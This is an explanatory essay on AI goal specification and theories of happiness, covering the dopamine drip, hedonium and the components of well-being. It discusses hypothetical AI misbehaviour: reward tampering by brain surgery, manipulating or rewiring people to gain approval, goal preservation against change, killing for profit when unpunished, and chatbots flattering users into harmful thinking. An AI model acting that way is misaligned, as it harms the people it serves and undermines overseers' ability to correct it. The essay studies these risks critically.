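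Loosemore's other safeguard is "checking code", which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but had also warned that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anyone before asking. This answers the example well, because a rule that requires permission is different from a goal of winning approval.

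The rule still has to specify what counts as permission. When a reader pressed him on this, Loosemore suggested that the machine could consult everyone on the planet about any plan that involved force and drop it if anybody objected. The reader pointed out that a machine can manipulate people with text alone, and that its concept of force might not cover this. Loosemore thought the weak constraints would prevent manipulation, because it is linked to deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness. A concept that rests on thousands of small links is hard to get badly wrong if the links fail independently, but the reader had little confidence that they would. If they all came from the same flawed training, for instance, many could be wrong in the same direction.

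### Would the machine repair itself?

Loosemore ends with the optimistic prediction that if anyone does build the logical kind of machine, it will notice that its known fallibility contradicts the doctrine of infallibility. It will then redesign itself to consider as much context as possible, becoming a swarm relaxation system with the checking code in the most secure place it can find. In the longer version, the engineers enlist the machine to help redesign it long before it has access to any dopamine. It recommends the change because it predicts that it will otherwise become unstable, and human values play no part in its reasons.

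This is probably the weakest part of Loosemore's case. A machine has good reason to repair its reasoning, but it will judge each repair by the goal it already has. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. An agent might still change its goals so that others will trust it, or because one of its goals is to become compassionate. A nanny that wanted to become compassionate might repair itself much as Loosemore predicts, but its programmers would first have had to give it that goal. Without that goal, a nanny that learned to doubt its conclusions might only check the dosage more carefully.

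### Values learned along with language

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel offers a newer argument, based on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He claims that intelligence and values don't separate in these models because the models learn both from the same human writing.

Heylighen begins with the number of options an intelligent system faces. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could examine them all and pick the best, so any intelligent system needs a way to ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. AI researchers call the difficulty of doing this the frame problem. In Heylighen's account, animals solved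 it by evolving perception and values together, so that they notice what matters to their survival. Language models avoid it by learning which words plausibly come next, and what is plausible depends on the values as well as the knowledge of the people who wrote the text they learn from.

A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not write "OK". If asked for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model might propose new materials, but Heylighen thinks it would never propose human flesh, even if it knew how to turn flesh into paperclips. By the same reasoning, a model asked to increase human happiness would suggest better health care or more time with friends, and would not suggest the drip.

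Heylighen's numbers rule out an exhaustive search, but a maximiser doesn't need one. Chess programs beat the best human players after looking at a tiny fraction of the possible games. They concentrate on moves that tend to lead to winning, and they don't need human values to do so. A happiness maximiser might likewise learn to concentrate on whatever raised its score. Heylighen agrees that a model forced by its developer to maximise one quantity would be likely to exploit loopholes. But he expects it to be too inflexible to overpower humanity, since the real world contains endless obstacles that no system could list in advance. The real world is far less tidy than a chessboard, but people pursue single ambitions in it without listing every obstacle first.

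A model that writes decent sentences also may not have decent goals. Human writing includes the words of swindlers and villains, and a good predictor of text has to learn those too. Heylighen replies, in effect, that most public writing condemns such conduct, and that developers then train the models further on people's judgments of their answers. But he warns that developers and users thereby select models for pleasing people, and says that chatbots have encouraged some users in paranoid or suicidal thinking. A model selected to please people may know a great deal about human values and still serve them badly.

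His account does help the critics with a problem of timing. In the older scenarios, programmers fix the goal before the machine is clever enough to understand happiness, so its later understanding cannot help them write it. Language models first acquire most of their knowledge from text, and developers do much of the shaping of their behaviour afterwards. Developers can therefore appeal to an idea of happiness that the model already has, although only experiments can show whether training makes the model act on it. This does not refute the orthogonality thesis, since a model with human values is one of the many possible combinations of intelligence and goals, but it is a reason to think that developers who start from human writing are unlikely to end up with an arbitrary one.

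### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard later found a serious fault in his 2001 proposal. He concedes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015; first released in 2014) that rewarding a machine for people's expressions of happiness may cause it to alter people so that they express more. He pictures a machine that earns its reward by helping someone, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward keeps coming whether it helps or not. He identifies this with Bostrom's perverse instantiation. The machine in his example can tell a happy person from a smiley, but it produces happy people by a method nobody wanted.

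The book also describes a company whose chief executive tells its AI to maximise profits. The AI understands that killing and stealing have legal consequences, and it avoids both as long as those consequences would reduce profits. If it can escape the consequences, it will kill and steal. Hibbard concludes that a machine will respect social norms only if its instructions include them. This is very close to the reply that a machine may know what people meant without caring.

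His remedy is to change whose judgment counts. Suppose each of *n* people rates her own life in a possible future *w* on a scale from 0 to 1. His first formula, slightly simplified, averages the ratings that people would give once they were living in that future:

U(w) = (1/n) × Σ rating of w by each person as she will be in w

The drip does extremely well on this formula, because people on it would presumably rate their lives near 1. The revised formula uses people as they are before the machine starts to act:

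U(w) = (1/n) × Σ rating of w by each person as she is now

If people today would rate life on the drip at 0.1 on average, it scores 0.1, and the machine can't improve the score by altering them later. To get the ratings, the machine would build a model of each person and let the modelled person explore a simulation of the future. This method blocks the brain surgery if the models are accurate. It also means that people would bring all their present prejudices to judging ways of life they may not understand.

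### What follows if the critics are right

If their argument about understanding succeeds, a superintelligence would know what people mean by "increase human happiness" at least as well as people do, and would know that most of them would reject the drip, the jars and the smiley faces. This would rule out every catastrophe that depends on the machine not knowing these things.

To rule out the drip itself, the critics must also assume that the machine has what people meant as its goal, treats their objections as evidence about its goal, or accepts those objections as a limit on its plans. Loosemore expects this of any coherent intelligence, and Heylighen expects something similar of systems that learn from human writing, but neither shows that it must be true of every superintelligence. Even a machine that met this condition would have to decide what to do when people disagree about what happiness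 is, and some philosophers would not object to the drip.

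## The view that a world of pure pleasure would be good

Some philosophers could accept every detail of the dopamine drip story and still deny that the outcome is a catastrophe. If the people on the drip feel better than anyone has ever felt, and go on feeling that way, a hedonist may think the machine has done them a great deal of good.

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good for anyone. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, counting everyone who feels either. A person can accept the claim about well-being and reject the one about action. She might think the drip would be good for her neighbour but that it would be wrong to put him on it.

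### Why pleasure might be the only good

Hardly anyone disputes that pleasure is good for the person who feels it. Pummer (2017) points out that most philosophers who think several things are good for people include pleasure among them, so they disagree with hedonists only about whether it is the sole good. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the present-day hedonist Sharon Rawlette treats the goodness of pleasure as something people can observe. Someone enjoying a hot bath doesn't need an argument that it feels good, but she might well need one to show that knowledge benefits her even if it never gives anyone any satisfaction.

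The classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the ultimate good could only be "Desirable Consciousness". He asked readers to consider a relation to the world that they value, such as knowing the truth, apart from the experiences that accompany or result from it. He thought that on reflection they would find nothing desirable in the relation itself.

In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp turns this into a story about a woman he calls R. She writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. Perhaps a sense of duty keeps her going. Crisp doubts that such a life has any value for R herself, however much it benefits her readers.

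People nevertheless say that they value achievement for its own sake, and a hedonist has to explain why. Crisp starts from the old observation that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. A woman absorbed in restoring a boat will probably enjoy her weekend more than one who keeps checking whether she is having fun. She is therefore better off caring about the boat for its own sake, even if only the enjoyment benefits her. Crisp adds that hunter-gatherer groups probably rewarded successful members with food and esteem, which would have taught people to prize achievement whether or not they enjoyed it. He accepts that evolution also explains why people seek pleasure, but thinks the value of pleasure depends less on what other people admire.

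The case of R shows at most that a good life needs pleasure. It doesn't show that a good life needs nothing else, which would also have to be true for a world of pure pleasure to be ideal. A critic could say that people benefit from enjoying real achievements, and that neither the enjoyment nor the achievement is worth much alone. Crisp asks why achievement can't benefit anyone on its own if it contributes alongside enjoyment. But many things contribute only in combination, as fuel gives heat only when there is oxygen.

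Crisp also invented one of the best-known objections to his own view. A soul in heaven has to choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, and that of an oyster, which feels like floating very drunk in a warm bath and can last as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life is better. Crisp replies, following Mill, that someone who has enjoyed both cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* may judge that no amount of lemonade would make up for losing the novel. A hedonist who agrees would not want a superintelligence to fill the world with mild contentment.

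The angel then offers to change the soul's desires, so that it would want the oyster's experiences very strongly throughout its life. Crisp thinks the hedonist must now accept that the oyster's life would be better. This offer is much closer to what a superintelligence could do. If it could make people want the warm bath more, it would not have to give them anything as good as Haydn's life.

### Whose happiness counts

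Nothing in the case for hedonism so far is specific to human beings. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out "any pleasure of any sentient being", where a sentient being is one that can feel pleasure or pain. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) defend this view in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. They say that if an insect feels pleasure, its pleasure has value in itself, and that we can learn whether it feels pleasure only from evidence about its body and behaviour. They know of no scientific reason to think that pigs feel less than dogs, although people find it easier to imagine what a dog is feeling.

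Singer and de Lazari-Radek also give an evolutionary reason to trust the principle of caring equally about everyone's good. We would expect evolution to make people care about themselves, their relatives and those who might return a favour, because this helped our ancestors leave descendants. Sacrificing one's own interests to help strangers usually has the opposite effect. From this, they infer that the principle is more likely to come from reason than from an inherited bias. They call the argument persuasive but not decisive. Crisp, who is sympathetic to hedonism, rejects it because he thinks pure self-interest is just as far from what evolution would favour.

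If Sidgwick was right, "increase human happiness" and "increase happiness" are different goals. Suppose a machine has enough energy either to keep a million people alive with 10 units of pleasure each, or to run digital minds with 10 billion units in total. It would keep the people alive if told to increase human happiness, because the digital minds aren't human, but it would run the digital minds if told to increase happiness, because they would have 1,000 times as much pleasure. A hedonistic utilitarian would therefore object that "increase human happiness" ignores almost everyone who could be happy, much as other people would object to an instruction to increase only the happiness of Belgians.

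The most efficient way to carry out the broader instruction would be to make hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman introduced the term in a 2012 essay on whether pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy to produce. Bostrom has described how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make it. The AI would first turn matter into computronium, the best possible material for computing, and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Human brains would be a poor design for this purpose because they use much of their energy on other functions, such as breathing, balance and memory.

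### Is the revulsion a bias?

Most people who hear about hedonium dislike the idea. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong, *hedonium is ai alignment*, argues that they are mistaken about what they want. It compares them to a man who has only ever seen one-dollar bills. Offered a large pile of ones or a smaller pile of hundreds, he takes the ones, because in his experience a bigger pile has always been worth more. The essay says people similarly prefer a human future because every happy being they know well is a human or an animal. It adds that if our descendants gradually evolved into a new species, most of us would still want them to be happy, which suggests that we never cared about the species as such.

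The essay treats the love of variety in the same way. In its example, you can spend ten seconds at a beach, or five there and five at a waterfall, and every second is equally pleasant. Most people prefer the trip with the waterfall. The essay suggests that they are imagining a small thrill when the scene changes, although the pleasantness of each second already includes it. Without this double counting, the two trips should seem equally good. By similar steps, the essay concludes that a lifetime of staring at a blank wall in perfect bliss is better than a fairly happy middle-class American life.

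This directly challenges Yudkowsky's claim that a future without boredom would be nearly worthless, and the warning about double counting is a good one. It is hard to imagine endless repetition without also imagining being bored by it, and the people in a bliss loop would not be bored. But the essay also needs to show that the value of a life is just the sum of the value of its moments. It argues that a complete description of everyone's experiences would leave nothing else for value to depend on. The sum view doesn't follow from this, because a complete description would include whether the experiences were all alike, and someone who prefers a varied life could say that value depends on that too.

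Other critics doubt that hedonium would contain lives. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* suggests that the most efficiently produced pleasure might belong to beings that never make plans or change their beliefs, or might consist of isolated moments that belong to no lasting being. Singer and de Lazari-Radek can accept this, since they hold that value lies in conscious experiences. It is harder to accept for someone who came to hedonism by asking what is good for people, because hedonium may contain nobody for the pleasure to be good for.

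Some advocates of bliss would not make hedonium yet. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians should work for "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". People would feel wonderful all the time, but somewhat less wonderful when things went badly, so they could still notice problems and deal with them. This is much more attractive than hedonium, but it is advice for the present, and the paper doesn't say that raw pleasure would be a worse end state.

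### If a superintelligence acted on the moral truth

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence could reason about ethics, and so would not turn the world into paperclips. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that we could rely on this only if three disputed claims were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

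Suppose all of that is true, and hedonistic utilitarianism is the correct moral theory. A superintelligence would then work this out and have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as it could into hedonium. It would take apart human bodies along with everything else, because their atoms could produce far more pleasure in another arrangement. It would replace humanity in this way whatever goal its makers had given it, whether that was increasing human happiness or making paperclips.

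Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, and he does not claim that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. His conditional argument still matters to anyone who hopes that a machine wiser than people would be kind to them, because such a machine would be good for humanity only if the true morality allowed humanity to survive.

He also describes a gloomier possibility in an earlier blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014). Perhaps every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and people have evolved to believe otherwise. Pleasure minus suffering would then be negative for every possible population and zero for an empty world, so a machine that maximised this difference would have to kill every sentient being.

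If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but machines don't automatically act on moral truth, the people who build them would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe as a whole.

### One galaxy for people

Bostrom suggests a compromise for that situation. The machine could turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leave a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so the hedonist would give up roughly one part in a hundred billion of what she wanted. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this to leaving no preserve. He admits that someone with this preference doesn't always put morality first, but says they could still give it great weight.

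Häggström argues that preserving the Milky Way would be a huge sacrifice by the standards of hedonistic utilitarianism, even though it is a tiny fraction of the universe. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way. Suppose 10^24 beings could thrive in the preserve, while converting it would produce 10^45 even happier beings. Choosing the preserve would then give up 10^21 happy beings for each one it protected, which a hedonistic utilitarian should consider far worse than every crime in history. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and says he doesn't know what he would do.

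Häggström is right if hedonistic utilitarianism is true and everyone knows it. The fraction makes more sense as part of a bargain between people who disagree. Hedonists who might otherwise get nothing would get nearly every galaxy, and people who love human life would lose very little that they could ever have visited. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers trade or compromise between people with different moral views the most likely route to a mostly great future if such a future isn't easy to reach, though only under the right conditions. One condition is presumably that neither side already controls the superintelligence, because a side that did would have little need to bargain.

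### Chosen and imposed wireheading

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain instead of improving the person's life. People might object to the state the victims end up in or to the fact that nobody asked them, and stories about wireheading usually combine the two. Loosemore separated them in a reply to a reader, where he doubted the sanity only of someone who would force wireheading on everyone, not of someone who would allow it for those who thought it would make them happy. He regards voluntary wireheading as a serious, unanswered question.

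The lack of consent explains a lot of the horror in the original story, as we can see by changing one thing at a time. If the machine dragged everyone from their homes and forced them into a life of good friends, interesting work and excellent health, most people would object, although they would have little to say against the life itself. But if a widow with incurable pain learned all about the electrodes, tried them for a week, went home for a month to think, and then asked to have them permanently, many people would let her, even if they felt sad about it.

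The lack of consent doesn't seem to explain the whole objection. If every person on Earth made the widow's choice, nobody would have been wronged, but there would be no more music, children or science, and many people would still think something terrible had happened. Hedonium made in an empty galaxy is an even clearer case, because nobody lives there to give or refuse consent. Anyone who would rather see that galaxy full of civilisations than hedonium is objecting to the final state.

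Consent also protects people only if their wishes are still their own when they give it. A machine would get consent too easily if it could manipulate people, as Loosemore's reader feared, or alter their desires, as the angel offers to do for the soul.

A hedonistic utilitarian can say that forcing people is normally wrong because it frightens them and because they usually know best what they enjoy. These reasons may be weak when a superintelligence does the forcing. Suppose that forcing someone onto the drip causes one day of terror, which counts as minus 1,000, and that each day on the drip counts as plus 10 and each ordinary day as plus 2. Over fifty years, forcing the person yields about 181,500, while leaving them alone yields 36,500. The utilitarian could object that the machine has miscalculated or that a policy of force would cause suffering elsewhere, but if neither is true, she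 has to approve of the force.

Someone who is a hedonist only about well-being has a better answer. Crisp notes that his view is compatible with moral values that have nothing to do with pleasure, so such a hedonist can say that the drip would be good for people but that it would be wrong to force it on them. If they all chose it freely, she would ask any remaining objectors who was worse off. Nobody on the drip would miss music, and people may not be harmed by losing something if they never feel the loss.

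Even a hedonist would have reason to fear a machine told to maximise pleasure, because hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. In 2003 Crisp took it to be any experience that a person wants, while having it, because of how it feels. Crisp (2006), the published version of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends the view that enjoyment has a distinctive feeling. On the earlier account the machine would have to make minds that want things, while on the later one it might only have to produce the feeling. Singer and de Lazari-Radek say that the nature of pleasure needs more work. They are also unsure whether pleasure and pain belong on a single scale, which the machine would need to settle before it could subtract one from the other. If its makers chose the wrong definition, it might fill a hundred billion galaxies with devices that felt nothing, which a hedonist would consider worthless.

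## What happiness is made of

A machine's makers could also wrongly define parts of happiness other than pleasure. People use the word for being in good spirits, being satisfied with one's life, getting what one wants and living well. These usually come together. Someone who enjoys her work is probably also cheerful at dinner, content with how things are going and close to a few people. To find out whether one of these things is good in itself, the philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, recommends imagining that a person has it without its usual accompaniments. Winning the lottery, for example, is evidently not good in itself, because a winner who immediately lost every penny in a foolish investment would not have benefited.

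A machine that maximised one component of happiness could separate it in reality from the others, which philosophers do only in imagination. It would supply the other components only when that was the most efficient way to increase the one it was maximising. The outcomes described below are inferred from the definitions, on the assumption that the machine maximises a single component, and nobody has observed them. A machine that raised one component modestly and left the rest of life alone need not cause any of them.

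### Felt pleasure

Felt pleasure is the pleasantness of an experience while it lasts. John Locke thought it was a simple sensation that nobody could explain to someone who had never felt it. In 1930 the philosopher C. D. Broad suggested that it is more like a tone that other experiences have, on a scale from very pleasant to very unpleasant. Heathwood passes on a comparison with loudness, which people hear only as a quality of some sound, such as a trumpet or a jackhammer.

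Eating a cracker can provide felt pleasure and almost nothing else. Daniel Haybron, the philosopher who devised the example, thinks that if you bite into a saltine in a neutral mood and enjoy the salty crunch, you may be no happier than you were before. Heathwood agrees. Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, observes that even an intense pleasure, such as sex, can leave a person emotionally unmoved.

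The electrodes and hedonium described in earlier sections are what felt pleasure might look like on its own, but the details depend on what pleasure is. A machine could make minds that feel only pleasure if Locke is right, but on Broad's view each mind would also need some experience that is pleasant, even if it were just a faint hum.

An example from Heathwood is a problem for Broad's view, on which pleasantness belongs to an experience as loudness belongs to a sound. Heathwood dislikes the taste of olives, and he imagines a man called Thorsten who gets exactly the same taste and loves it. If Broad were right, the taste would have to be equally pleasant to both. The difference seems to lie in their attitudes to it.

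### Enjoyment as an attitude

Fred Feldman (2002), in *The Good Life*, defends a hedonism based entirely on such attitudes. He calls them "attitudinal pleasure", which a person has when he enjoys some state of affairs, or is pleased, glad or delighted about it. Feldman imagines a man called Stoicus, who has no interest in sensory pleasure and gets none. Stoicus wants peace and quiet, has it, and is thoroughly pleased with his life. A hedonist who counted only pleasant sensations would have to score that life at zero, which seems absurd given how much Stoicus enjoys it.

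The theory also covers sensory pleasure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life* explains that Feldman thinks a sensation is a pleasure only because the person having it is pleased to be having it. This accounts for the olives, and for how a foot massage and a solved crossword clue can both be pleasures when they feel nothing alike.

Critics think the theory leaves out enjoyment. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics gives the case of a teacher who has missed an appointment with a student and is pleased that she feels guilty, because in the past she would not have cared. It would still be odd to call her guilt a pleasure.

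An attitude has to be about something, and a machine maximising this component could choose whatever was easiest to provide. It might make everyone ecstatic that seven is a prime number, since that will always be true. If Mason's worry is justified, it might even build minds that were "pleased" in Feldman's sense but felt nothing.

### The overall emotional condition

Haybron thinks that when parents say they just want their children to be happy and healthy, they mean the children's emotional condition rather than a run of pleasant experiences. Happiness in this sense is roughly the opposite of being anxious or depressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three groups of states that make it up. "Endorsement" covers joy as opposed to sadness. "Engagement" covers vitality and flow (being absorbed in what one is doing). "Attunement" covers tranquillity, confidence and a feeling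 of expansiveness, and its opposites include stress. A person can have some of these states without the others. For example, a new parent may be joyful and absorbed but rarely calm.

Moods are deeper than the pleasure of eating a cracker because they change how a person responds to everything else. An anxious man is more fearful, enjoys less and watches for trouble. A mood can also persist when the person doesn't feel it. Suppose a depressed woman laughs at a friend's joke and feels fine for ten minutes. We wouldn't say her depression had lifted, because she is still likely to sink back into it. Haybron calls this tendency a mood propensity and counts it as part of how happy or unhappy she is now. He compares happiness to health, which also includes how a body tends to behave and not just what it is doing at the moment.

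People can be in good emotional condition while lacking most of the other components. Heathwood describes someone who gets brief, intense headaches but has learned not to dwell on the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Ned, who is happy although his wife and friends secretly hate him. On Haybron's theory, their hatred means that Ned is not doing well, even though he is happy.

Rossi (2018) accepts the general approach but would include sensory pleasures and exclude mood propensities. Heathwood suspects that Haybron and his rivals are using the same name for different things, which may well be true.

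Haybron illustrates his theory with a security robot that monitors threats and has an alert level summing up how safe its surroundings are. He thinks a person's emotional condition similarly sums up how her life is going relative to her goals. A machine that maximised emotional condition would in effect lock everyone's alert level at "all clear". People would be serene and full of energy even at a child's funeral or in a burning house. They would also never feel anger, which Aristotle thought people should cultivate when it is fitting.

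### Satisfaction with one's life

L. W. Sumner, who defends the life satisfaction theory, describes satisfaction as a positive response to the conditions of one's life. It has a thinking part, judging that one's life is going well on balance, and a feeling part, finding it rewarding. Psychologists usually measure life satisfaction by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal."

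How people judge their lives can differ from how they feel. Heathwood imagines a woman with a high-powered career who judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals, although she is anxious, annoyed and exhausted from day to day. Large surveys suggest that life ratings and feelings respond to different things. In a global sample described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, household income correlated at 0.44 with how people rated their lives but only at 0.17 with their positive feelings.

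To be satisfied, a person needs a standard for what is good enough, and her values may not determine that standard. One woman might reasonably be content with a life she rates at two out of ten, while another is content only with a nine. A cancer patient may become more satisfied than he was before the diagnosis because he now values fortitude and gratitude, yet still believe he is worse off. A machine could therefore make people more satisfied by changing their ideals instead of improving their lives. In the extreme case, everyone would be satisfied with anything short of agony.

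The psychologist Norbert Schwarz found that people who had just come across a dime on a photocopier reported more satisfaction with their lives as a whole. Researchers still argue about how far such findings undermine these judgments. If the effect is real, a machine designed only to raise people's judgments of their lives could do so by leaving dimes for them to find.

Sumner's own view contains a partial defence. He thinks that life satisfaction is happiness, but that it amounts to well-being only if it is informed and autonomous. The first condition excludes cases like one from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a businessman dies content because he never learns that his wife is unfaithful, his children despise him and his partner is embezzling from the firm. The second requires that a person judge her life by her own standards, not ones produced by manipulation. If a machine secretly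 lowered everyone's ideals, their satisfaction would fail this test. If a woman read the Stoic philosopher Epictetus and decided to want less, her satisfaction would presumably pass. It is less clear whether people's satisfaction would pass if a machine very persuasively recommended Epictetus to everybody.

The theory also offers little guidance about those who never consider their lives as a whole, including dogs, small children and some contented adults. The Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories have the same implications as a theory Derek Parfit described, in which a life goes well if it is the life the person wants overall. Other philosophers think a person's particular wants matter more.

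### Getting what one wants

A desire can come true without making anybody happy. In Heathwood, in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, a man called Clay wants his funeral to be well attended and suspects that it won't be. He dies, and crowds come. Clay got what he wanted but no happiness from it. Heathwood infers that happiness at a given moment depends on what a person wants and believes at that moment. To be happy that the sun is shining is to want it to shine and believe that it does. His starting formula, which he later refines, is:

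Happiness at a time = Σ strength of each desire the person believes is satisfied − Σ strength of each aversion to something she believes is the case

Suppose a woman wants it to be sunny, with strength 3, and sees that it is. She also minds, with strength 5, that her brother won't return her calls. Her total is 3 − 5 = −2, so she is unhappy overall, though she is happy about the weather.

Under the formula, a machine could raise her score by getting her brother to telephone, by persuading her that he had, or by stopping her from minding that he hadn't. The last two may be much easier, and the formula gives all three the same credit. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* holds that a person benefits only if she has what she wants and is aware of having it. That rules out the lie, but the machine could still change her desires.

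"Wanting" also has more than one meaning. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Someone who goes reluctantly to a committee meeting wants to go only in the first sense. Sidgwick warned that even a strongly desired thing may turn out to be a "Dead Sea apple", disappointing once obtained. A machine that gave people whatever they pursued might often disappoint them in this way. And if it counted desires as satisfied whether or not anyone knew, it could satisfy many of people's desires after they were dead, as it could for Clay.

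### The exercise of capacities and virtue

A couch potato could have every component described so far. He enjoys his snacks, is in good spirits, thinks his life is going well and has everything he wants. Aristotle would not call him happy, because he lacks virtuous activity. Aristotle argued that what is good for a thing depends on its function, and that the human function is activity that expresses reason. Having a virtuous character is not enough on this view, because a person has to act on it.

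A person can also be virtuous while lacking much of the rest. Heathwood describes a student, Korva, who becomes convinced that eating meat from factory farms is wrong and gives it up for good. She enjoys her meals less, her friends and family tease her endlessly, she sees less of them, and her health suffers. If she is right, her life is morally better than it would have been, but Heathwood thinks it is worse for her. Kauppinen argues in *Virtue, Happiness, and Emotion* that if happiness is something people experience, virtue can at best be a reliable cause of it.

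Courage requires danger and generosity requires someone in need, so a machine that maximised virtuous activity might have to maintain both danger and need. If it maximised skill instead, it might make everyone practise chess and music long after they had stopped benefiting. Aristotle would object that virtue is not enough for happiness, since nobody is happy while being tortured. The Stoics thought that virtue was enough even then, so a machine that used their definition would have no reason to stop the torture.

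### Meaning

The philosopher Susan Wolf has argued that a life is meaningful when a person is actively engaged in projects of worth. The person has to care about the projects, and the projects have to deserve that care, but many surveys measure only how the person feels.

Heathwood thinks meaning can vary independently of how much a life benefits the person living it. Korva's sacrifice for a good cause may make her life more meaningful while making her worse off. A man who spends ten years nursing his wife through dementia may feel little pleasure, sleep badly, wish things were different and still be certain that what he is doing matters.

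If a machine maximised only people's sense of meaning, it could convince them that sorting pebbles was cosmically important. Requiring that the activity also have real worth would rule this out, but many worthwhile projects consist of fixing a problem. The machine might therefore leave diseases uncured, or create new ones, so that people could have the satisfaction of working on them.

### What the psychologists list

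Carol Ryff divides living well more finely, into six dimensions, and a person can have any one of them without much else that is good in life. A swindler may have plenty of self-acceptance, meaning he is at ease with himself, faults included. A man plotting revenge has purpose. A crank who judges everything by his own standards and never yields to social pressure has what Ryff calls autonomy. Someone who keeps a spotless house but is very bored has mastery of her environment. A lonely student may have personal growth, and a family sheltering from bombs may have warm, trusting relationships.

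A machine could overdo any of these. To maximise mastery, it might confine each person to a single room that she could manage perfectly. To maximise growth, it might erase people's learning every few years so that they could learn it all again. To maximise self-acceptance, it could remove the capacity for shame, so that even a swindler would accept himself.

Ryan and Deci's shorter list consists of autonomy, competence and relatedness. They use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, in a way one endorses, which differs from Ryff's sense. Someone can therefore be autonomous while following her doctor's advice or relying on her sister. A volunteer who gladly takes on a job that she is bad at, among strangers, has autonomy but little competence or relatedness. A child prodigy whose parents force him to practise has competence without autonomy, and a teenager whose loving family make every decision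 for him has relatedness without autonomy. If a machine pursued relatedness alone, everyone might live like that teenager. If it pursued autonomy alone, it could alter people until they endorsed the tasks they already had. It could easily supply competence through a computer game whose difficulty always stayed just below the player's skill.

Seligman's five elements of well-being are positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA). To count as an element, something must contribute to well-being, many people must pursue it for its own sake, and researchers must be able to define and measure it independently of the other elements. The last requirement implies that a person can have one element without another. Seligman's examples of people who pursue accomplishment for its own sake include bridge players who play only to win, whether or not they enjoy it, and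 some of whom cheat. Gamblers who spend all night absorbed at a slot machine have engagement without accomplishment. An AI that maximised engagement could score well by building everyone a slot machine.

All the lists include relationships (positive relations, relatedness, relationships) and some form of being good at things (mastery, competence, accomplishment). Only Seligman includes positive emotion. He leaves out autonomy, which the other lists include in different senses, and Ryan and Deci leave out meaning. These omissions don't necessarily contradict Huta and Waterman's review, which found growth and meaning in every model it examined, because a theory can involve something without listing it. Ryan and Deci, for example, regard growth as a result of meeting the needs on their list.

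Philosophers' lists are often longer. William Frankena's list of apparent goods, which Heathwood reproduces, has eighteen entries, including friendship, achievement, freedom, beauty, knowledge, a good reputation and the just distribution of goods. Heathwood thinks some are redundant and others, such as health, are good mainly for what they lead to. That may be right, but a machine could not identify those entries from the list alone.

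### Duration, variety and order

Some features, most obviously length, belong to a whole life and not to any moment in it. A longer life is better if the years are good, but this raises the problem of the oyster in Crisp's story again. In 1927, J. M. E. McTaggart described a similar creature that had very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain.

Heathwood defends the conclusion that a long enough oyster life would be better than any human one. If the best human life so far lasted 100 years, a life twice as long, with each year 95 per cent as good, would surely be better, since its total would be 1.9 times as great. Repeating the step gives a better life each time. After fourteen doublings, the life lasts 1,638,400 years and its total is about 8,000 times the original. Heathwood stops there and says that this is the oyster's life.

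His fourteen steps don't reduce the quality of life to an oyster's. After them, each year is still worth 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent, of a year in the best human life, and most people would be happy with that. Getting down to 1 per cent takes about ninety doublings, which makes the life about 10^29 years long. The logic is unaffected, because it allows any number of doublings. But one could resist the conclusion by arguing that the value of a life is not the sum of the value of its years, or that nobody's intuitions about a life of 10^29 years are reliable. A machine that maximised duration and ignored quality would keep everybody barely conscious for as long as physically possible.

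Frankena's list includes variety, as "adventure and novelty". Adding up moments, as in the essay in defence of hedonium, leaves variety out, so a formula that counted it would have to compare the moments with one another. Too much variety is also bad. A child who passes through twelve foster homes has had a varied life, and a machine that maximised variety would prevent people from keeping their friends.

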